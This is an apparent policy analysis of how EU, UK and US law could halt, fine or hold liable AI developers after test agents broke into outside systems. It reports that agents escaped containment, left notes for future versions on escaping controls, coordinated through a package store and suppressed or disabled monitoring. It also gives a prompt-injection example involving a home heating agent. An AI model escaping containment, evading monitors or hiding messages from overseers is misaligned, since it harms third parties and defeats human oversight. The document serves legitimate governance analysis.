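The Commission has had these powers since 2 August, but by early December it had sent only demands for information and had announced no request under Article 93. European regulators have, however, used other laws to stop AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, only in Italy.

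The main limit of Article 93 is that it only covers a model's availability on the EU market. If an American developer's agent attacks a server in Lyon from a data centre in Texas, withdrawing the model from that market would cut off European customers but would not stop the agent. Brando Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not on any market.

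Article 93 may be more useful as a source of pressure. The Commission could threaten to restrict a developer's commercial model until the developer secured its test environments, wherever they were. A large developer would probably comply to avoid losing its European customers. The Commission's case would be strongest if the commercial model and the one that escaped came from the same pre-training run, because its guidelines treat them as a single model.

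### Calls for a British shutdown power

British regulators can stop particular uses of AI. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, and the medicines regulator can take an unsafe medical device off the market. Nobody in Britain has the power to stop a general-purpose model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

In an extreme emergency, UK ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These last for up to 30 days, and Parliament has to approve them within a week. No government has used this power, and ministers would have to work out the rules for an AI shutdown during the crisis.

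Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a dedicated emergency power. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure. He also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres that threatened national security.

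Shutting down a data centre would stop any agent running there, including one built on a downloaded model. It might also cut off hospital records and bank payments that use the same building. A safer power would let ministers order the operator to disconnect only one customer's machines. Neither power would stop a model that runs abroad, as most frontier models do.

In October the Lords added a government clause on agents to the Bill. None of the aims that ministers have given for the clause requires a general shutdown power. Separately, the Bill as introduced would let ministers give directions to regulated organisations to protect national security. Ministers could perhaps tell a water company to disconnect its agent, but they could not give directions to the model's developer unless a regulator had designated the developer as a critical supplier.

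The Commons business committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The government has not yet formally replied. Burnham's principle of human control at every level is hard to guarantee if the state can't stop a dangerous model, but Reynolds opposes a frontier AI law, which makes such a power unlikely for now.

The American order in June caused the opposite problem, when British users lost access to Fable 5 and their government had no power to reverse the decision. A British power to shut down models would not reduce this dependence on American decisions, so Kelly's article argues that British firms should also rely less on foreign technology.

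### Pauses by the companies themselves

Developers have stopped their own work without a government order. Anthropic paused training in late July while it dealt with its agents' break-ins. In September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training. Such decisions can cover training and internal testing, where most of the 2026 incidents happened and where governments' powers are weakest.

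A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. OpenAI paused its ExploitGym test for only three days in early July, and the agents soon had a new message board. The September delay did not hold the company back for long either, since AISI published test results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December.

Some chief executives want the whole industry to slow down. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that safety research needed a pause to catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss it.

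A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If companies agree to pause together, they may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Governments could solve both problems by requiring a pause by law and checking that every company complied, but none of the three jurisdictions has proposed this.

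| Who decides | What they can stop | Procedure | Outside review | Publicly used in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Foreign access, and in practice all access | Private letter with immediate effect | Narrow, and no court has ruled | Yes, against Anthropic |
| European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | Reasons and normally a hearing | EU courts | No |
| UK ministers | No general power; emergency regulations in extreme cases | Approval by Parliament within a week | British courts | No |
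| Developer | Anything on its own computers | Its own choice | None required | Yes, by Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Weights that people have already downloaded

A stop order works on an agent that runs on a closed model because the agent has to contact the developer's computers at every step. If the developer cuts off access, the agent stops almost immediately, although any programs it has left on other people's machines may keep running.

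When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the ability to restrict or stop the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, which a user can download in about 13 minutes at one gigabit per second. The user can then run agents on it without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original file, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove their copies, but everyone who has already downloaded the model still has it and can remove its safeguards or ignore any later fix.

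Governments would have to act against the users or restrict what they need. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips and rented computing power are obvious candidates, because a large swarm of agents needs a lot of both. A single agent on a small model may need only one good computer, and export controls are unlikely to stop someone from getting one.

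The US government would also face legal obstacles if it tried to prevent the publication of model weights. Its export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech but recommends that any licensing system include safeguards for speech even so. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

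Officials therefore have to find a serious danger before the weights are public. The White House framework exempts open models from its review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The EU applies its full systemic-risk duties to the largest open models, but the Code of Practice sometimes lets a company send its full safety report up to 15 working days after release, when a recall could no longer retrieve downloaded copies.

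## Fines, lawsuits and liability

A regulator can fine a company whose agent breaks into someone else's computers, a government can sue it, and the victim can claim compensation. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026 under laws much older than AI agents. The EU's AI Act allows far larger fines than any American AI law. From 9 December, new EU rules will also let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. A business whose servers were broken into by an agent will still usually have to prove fault, which is hard when nobody told the agent to break in.

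### Fifteen states, then Alabama and California

On 3 August, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, 15 state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. All of them were Republicans (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They told OpenAI to keep records, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape the company's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data-privacy laws, according to Dempsey.

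The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of test that led to the attack until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Their letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could lawfully continue testing. It had more reason to obey the demand about records, because American courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

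Alabama, one of the 15, issued its subpoena on 20 August. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, wanted to know whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act by failing to ensure that its products were safe. By mid-September OpenAI had not handed over everything the state had asked for, according to *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026).

Concern about the attack crossed party lines. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. His office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with Californian law, according to its statement *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

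### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. He has two legal grounds:

- **Unfair competition.** State law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, but removed safeguards from the models it was testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
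- **Public nuisance.** The attorney general can also sue to end an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

Both grounds concern what OpenAI did and what it told the public, so Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in. Hacking laws would generally require him to prove that.

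The case depends heavily on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Attorney General Bonta points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it broke its internal policies and valued growth over safety. The alert in June and the overloaded package store in early July both came before the attack, which supports his claim that it was foreseeable.

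OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public. It is weaker evidence of foreseeability, because any incident OpenAI discovered after July can't show what it should have expected in July.

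OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also hurt the company's case, because a careful lab would prepare for such a widely known problem.

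Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, and says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

### How much California could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants.

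The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each person the company misled, the maximum for a million people would be $5 billion. California courts have some freedom in how they count. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, with each misleading communication about its pelvic implants counted as a separate violation.

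Nuisance cases can also be expensive. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case about lead paint in old homes. That paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has since closed the route its agents used. Bonta answers that the danger continues. He notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone.

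A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models might matter more than the money. No American statute imposes a binding containment rule, but the order would impose one on OpenAI alone, and a judge could punish violations as contempt of court.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's lawsuit includes claims of negligence and strict liability (liability without fault), according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Those claims require a link between the product and particular injuries. California's grounds fit the Hugging Face attack better, because the attack injured nobody and involved a model that was not on sale.

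### Penalties under the state AI laws

The title page of Bonta's complaint does not cite SB 53. That act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored its policies resembles a breach of such a framework, but to use SB 53 he would have to connect the allegation with OpenAI's published framework, which deals with far greater harm than the Hugging Face attack caused.

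From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted for maximums of $10 million and $30 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The act does not let victims sue for compensation.

Dempsey reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

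### Fines under the AI Act

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so only if the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the AI Act, or intentionally or negligently failed to cooperate with the Commission.

The maximum fine for a provider with turnover of €20 billion is 3%, or €600 million. If turnover is €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the higher €15 million limit applies.

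Once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will be able to impose the same maximum fines on both providers and deployers for most breaches. For small and medium-sized firms, however, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000 over its hiring agent. If the same start-up counted as the provider of a general-purpose model, it could in theory be fined €15 million, because the Act does not reduce the maximum for small model providers. The Commission does have to keep fines proportionate.

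The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. EU law generally forbids imposing a penalty that did not exist at the time of the act, so a provider could challenge a fine for the attack itself. The Commission could more safely fine a provider for a failure that continued after that date, such as not reporting an incident.

### The new Product Liability Directive

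Fines go to public budgets, so victims need another way to recover their losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

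A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider the product's cybersecurity, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale.

These points can be very hard to prove about an agent. According to an article in the National Law Review, there is often no precise explanation for why a generative AI system does something, so it fits poorly with traditional American tests for defective design. The directive eases this problem by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

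Suppose a family in Lyon buys an agent that controls their heating. A stranger hijacks the agent through an instruction hidden in an email and makes it turn off the boiler during a frost. The pipes burst and cause €12,000 of damage. The family could claim against the company that sold the agent, and against the model's developer if a defect in the model contributed. The companies could not reduce the family's compensation by blaming the stranger.

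The directive does much less for businesses. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A family could claim the cost of recovering photographs that an agent deleted, but neither Hugging Face nor a company that lost its customer database to an agent could claim anything under the directive.

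### A product that left the maker's control

A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The EU's Court of Justice considered the equivalent defence in the old directive in *Veedfald* (2001), where a hospital's flushing fluid had ruined a donor kidney. It said the defence mainly covers products that someone other than the producer has taken out of the production process, such as stolen goods. A developer could argue that an agent that escapes from a test is similar, because it left the developer's control before it was finished and without the developer's consent.

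The comparison is imperfect, since nobody stole the agent and it probably kept running on the developer's own computers. In *Veedfald*, the defence failed even though the hospital had made the fluid for its own use and never sold it. A developer that uses an unreleased agent to serve European customers might lose for the same reason. The defence is more likely to succeed for a developer that is only testing an agent, so someone whose home computer the agent damaged might have to rely on national negligence law.

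A manufacturer can also argue that the defect did not exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its model over the internet and replaces it every few months will rarely be able to use this defence. The developer of a model that users download can use it more easily, because other people may have altered their copies.

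The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI would have benefited most, since they cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive and now depend on 27 different national laws.

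### Claims under British law

Britain has no special right to compensation for harm caused by AI, so the victim's options depend on the kind of harm.

Consumer law is the UK's strongest law in this area. A retailer is responsible if its agent misleads shoppers or wrongly refuses refunds, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. The same maximum applies under competition law. If two retailers' pricing agents messaged each other and agreed to raise prices, the retailers could be liable even if no manager knew. There would probably be no agreement to punish if each agent only watched the other's prices and adjusted its own.

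Under UK data protection law, people can claim compensation if a breach of the rules causes them damage. But in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court made it difficult to sue on behalf of millions of people at once by requiring proof of each person's damage, so small losses are hardly worth pursuing.

Most other victims would have to sue for negligence. Suppose an agent breaks into a hosting company in Leeds, which spends £50,000 on an investigation and loses £150,000 of business. The company would have to prove that:

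1. the developer owed it a duty to take care
2. the developer's precautions fell below a reasonable standard
3. this failure caused the loss
4. the law allows compensation for that kind of loss

The claim could fail even if the developer had been very careless, because English courts generally do not award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship. The company would have a better case if the agent had damaged its equipment than if the agent had only forced it to shut down for a week.

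Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, follows the EU's old directive, so it is still doubtful whether the act covers software that someone downloads or uses over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the act.

The Commons business committee therefore had good reason to list inadequate redress among the ten gaps it identified. It proposes digital rights with remedies, which would help individuals. It also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which would be more useful to a hosting company, provided that victims could sue for a breach.

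The table compares the largest fines for a company with annual turnover of 20 billion in the local currency.

| Law | Maximum | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act duties for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €600 million |
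| EU, data protection | 4% of turnover or €20 million | €800 million |
| UK, data protection | 4% of turnover or £17.5 million | £800 million |
| UK, consumer law | 10% of turnover or £300,000 | £2 billion |

The United Kingdom has no law for frontier models. It can impose the largest fine in the table, but only on a company that has mistreated consumers, so it usually could not fine a company for a break-in at another firm's server.

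### Why banks are blocking agents

Large banks have moved to block AI agents because it is unclear who is responsible for what the agents do. British payment law helps explain their caution. A bank must usually refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent their bank password and asks it to buy a £40 kettle, but the agent spends £4,000 on coffee machines. The customer never agreed to that purchase, but gave the agent the means to make it. The bank could argue that sharing the password was grossly negligent. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the agent's developer may have limited its liability in its terms of use. Britain's compulsory refund scheme for people tricked into making payments would not help, because nobody committed fraud.

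A bank that blocks agents avoids these disputes, but its customers lose access to agents that work properly. Banks must let licensed payment firms access an account when the customer agrees, so they can't block every automated service. Lawmakers could extend that system to shopping agents by giving each one its own credentials and a spending limit. A payment above the limit would then clearly be unauthorised.

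### Who should pay when the agent chose the act

If an employee harms someone in the course of work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person that can commit one.

Courts could look instead at what the people behind the software knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about automated currency trades, Singapore's highest court examined the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. This makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling an agent to attack Hugging Face, so a court taking the same approach to that attack would find no intent.

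Negligence is more promising, because a court normally requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A developer might have been surprised in May 2026 that agents could use a package store to post messages to each other, but one that tests hacking agents in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it was not careless or did not cause the damage.

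An organisation that deploys an AI agent chooses its task, permissions and supervision, so making the organisation pay for harm the agent causes encourages it to choose them carefully. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for that advice. British regulators have also said that using an agent does not reduce an organisation's responsibility. However, a small firm can't inspect the model it rents, and may not have enough money to compensate someone who is seriously harmed.

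Only a model's developer can change the model's tendencies, and the developer usually has more money and better information than the others involved. Yet *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Some legal scholars favour strict liability for the most dangerous models, as many American states have for blasting with explosives. Victims would then not have to prove what went wrong inside a company's tests. Developers would object that they can't control how millions of customers use an agent, and that they would have to charge careful customers for the damage that careless ones cause.

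A court could divide the cost according to how much each company contributed to the harm. Suppose a law allowed the hosting company in Leeds to recover its full £200,000 from the firm that used the agent, the start-up that sold it and the developer of its model. The court might set their shares at 20%, 30% and 50%, or £40,000, £60,000 and £100,000. If the start-up had gone bankrupt, the hosting company would lose £60,000 unless the law made each company liable for the whole amount. Under that rule, it could collect all £200,000 from the developer, which would have to recover what it could from the others. The new EU directive makes companies jointly liable like this, but only for the limited kinds of harm it covers.

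Shared responsibility works best for agents on sale, because several companies control them. Without logs of the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, a court would have to guess each company's share of the responsibility. If an agent escapes during a developer's own test, the developer has nobody to share the cost with, unless an outside firm ran the test. The developer chose the task, removed the safeguards and built the sandbox, so it should pay even if nobody there intended the agent to escape.

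In practice, contracts can undo much of this. A large developer's terms can cap what it owes a business customer, often at about a year's fees. If the start-up paid the developer £30,000 a year, such a cap could prevent it from recovering more than that after compensating a victim. The hosting company never signed the contract, so the cap would not bind it, but it could sue the developer directly only if the law gave it a claim.

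## Developers abroad and cooperation between governments

Most frontier developers are American, and many of the best models with downloadable weights come from China. Foreign developers follow EU rules mainly because they want European customers. The British market gives them less reason to follow British rules, and ministers and critics disagree about how far Britain's new clause on agents would apply abroad. Governments already test models and write security advice together, but no treaty covers an agent that breaks into a computer in another country.

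### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of an AI system whose output is used in the EU.

A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU before it launches the model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

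A representative gives the AI Office a contact, but the provider complies because it wants to keep selling in the EU. For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, leaving would cost it €4 billion a year, so it will probably comply. If it earns only 2% there, or €400 million, the maximum fine would exceed a year of EU sales, and it might well leave.

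The EU has little power over a company that sells nothing there. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU, maintained that EU law did not apply to it, and had apparently paid nothing by late 2025.

If the European Commission makes a developer secure its test network as a condition of access to the EU market, people outside Europe benefit too, because the developer can't easily run a safer network for Europeans only.

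### Releases that came late to Europe

Several companies have launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere:

- Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority.
- Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 because the same authority objected to its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025.
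- Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms.
- OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in the United States in January 2025 and in Britain a month later, but initially left out the EU.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they did not directly cause any of these delays. When the companies gave a reason, they usually cited data protection or competition law. Repealing the AI Act would therefore not guarantee Europeans the newest agents on launch day. The GovAI figures support this conclusion, since they also show delayed or withheld releases in Britain, where the Act does not apply.

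### Chinese models that anyone can download

Market access matters much less when a developer gives its model away. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low price of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption, and warns that foreign-built systems could become embedded throughout the British economy.

Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows the limits of a regulator's power over a foreign developer. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores that week, but Italians could still download the model's weights and run the model on their own machines.

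The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. The AI Act still applies to a Chinese developer that offers a large model in the EU, but a developer with no European sales or staff has little to lose by ignoring the Act. In practice, regulators will have to deal with the European companies that build products on the model, which know much less than the developer about how it was trained.

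### Does Britain want power over AI firms everywhere?

In October Smith argued that the new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the British government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". On this reading, the Bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses the model.

The clause itself is narrower because it applies only to "regulated persons". A developer that sells a model to an energy company would not become one unless a regulator designated it as a critical supplier. A designated developer's duties, which the government's factsheet does not specify, would depend on later regulations.

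Smith is probably right that being abroad would not protect a developer. British cybersecurity law already covers some foreign companies. Since 2021, larger cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces based abroad have had to name a representative in Britain if they serve customers there.

Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had earlier proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's definition of a digital service, to find out whether the definition covered language models and agents. The change might have given a foreign developer duties simply because it served British customers, even if it had not been designated.

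The government's clause would therefore apply to foreign developers mainly through the British organisations that depend on them. It probably would not cover a test agent in Texas that breaks into a server in Leeds, because no British hospital or water company relies on the developer's test network. The critics' fear that the clause would give the government worldwide power seems exaggerated, but ministers could have avoided much of the argument by writing the limits into the clause instead of leaving them to regulations.

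Enforcement would also vary by developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, so a British regulator could serve them with an order fairly easily. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes model weights may have no staff or assets in Britain.

### Europe's dependence on American models

In their July paper for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the EU should depend less on American frontier models, invest in AI defences and develop a strategy for monitoring agents in real time.

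Their evidence of dependence includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to a group of companies that maintain important software, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. In June it gave access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic had good reasons to let defenders use the model first, but it also decided which European defenders got early access.

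The paper also cites the American export controls on Anthropic's next models and describes them as still in force, but the US government had lifted them by the time the paper came out on 6 July. The episode supports the paper's argument anyway, because European customers lost access overnight and the EU had no say in when they got it back.

The AI Office can do little about this problem because it cannot make an American company supply Europe or overrule an order from Washington. Only an alternative to American models would help, such as the models developed by the French company Mistral or Chinese models that can be downloaded. A European hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But CAISI found in tests that DeepSeek's agents were much easier to hijack than American ones, so the hospital might become more independent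 but less secure.

### Who is watching the agents?

Csernatoni and Pawlak use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, to show why monitoring is hard. It had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days, but only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly 90 agents each. A badly configured database then exposed 1.5 million access tokens. An investigator would struggle to find out which person was responsible for a particular agent among so many.

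The EU has bodies that look for cyberattacks. National response teams exchange warnings, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the platform for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Solidarity Act, a 2025 law, supports a network of centres that detect threats across borders. These bodies can notice an intrusion, but they usually can't tell whether an agent was behind it or who was running the agent. The AI Office could ask the agent's developer, but only if it knew who the developer was.

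The RubyGems attack supports the paper's diagnosis, because nobody publicly traced it to OpenAI for four months.

The AI Office could require developers, which already monitor many of their own agents, to send an automatic alert whenever they detect an agent inside a system it has no permission to use. Watching every agent directly would be a poor alternative, because agents read private emails, medical records and company secrets. The alerts would still not cover agents running on downloaded models, which the original developer cannot monitor.

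### Joint tests and security advice

Governments cooperate most on technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The AI Office represents the EU in the network and, unlike institutes such as AISI, is a regulator with legal powers.

In July 2025 several members published a joint exercise on testing agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity team examined how results change with testing choices such as the number of attempts an agent gets. Without this kind of work, two governments could test the same agent, get different scores and not know why.

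The network's members share methods, but a developer that lets AISI examine an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to the AI Office, and the network can't make the developer do so.

Security agencies have worked together for longer. In November 2023 the British and American cyber agencies published guidelines for secure AI development with partners from 16 other countries. Those guidelines and later joint advice on industrial equipment and agents are all voluntary. Britain is also building an AI defence partnership with the United States, which Burnham announced at the United Nations in September, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

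### Von der Leyen's talks on pacing

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also called for countries to work together on testing frontier models, as The News International reported in *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) contrasts her position with that of President Trump, who had shown little sympathy for the industry's warnings.

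Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the talks were to cover how public authorities could help the companies slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already named two forms of help, outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law that would let rivals coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025.

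The Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators, but the AI Act contains no exemption from competition law. The Commission enforces the EU's competition rules and could explain which safety agreements between companies it would accept. American authorities could still object to the same agreement, so the companies would probably want assurances from both.

### A compact or a convention in 2027?

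Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on his four principles. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham is aiming for agreement on the compact at the November 2027 summit, and has indicated that common principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), though he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner.

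The plan is still vague. An MP asked whether it would cover the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 27 November that details would follow after Miami.

By contrast, a White House official said the US government would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). In early September all the members, including Britain and the EU, agreed to the American-sponsored "Carolina principles" for new technologies. These recommend using existing rules for each sector where appropriate and adding new ones only for novel issues, as IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports. British diplomats could argue that agents which break into computers without orders are a novel issue.

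China is closer to Britain in wanting a global framework for governing AI. But at the same meeting, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, called for the United Nations to lead on standards and described open source as inherent to AI's development, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). That view of open source will be hard to reconcile with strict limits on downloadable models.

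Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to join the compact, because most frontier developers are based in the United States and many of the best open-weight models come from China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, adds that disagreements at home and a tight timetable make a deal even harder.

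A G20 agreement would also not be legally binding. The Commons business committee is therefore considering a convention, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. Alongside its November report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could help to secure one in 2027. In September it had asked the leading developers which common international requirements should be mandatory (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

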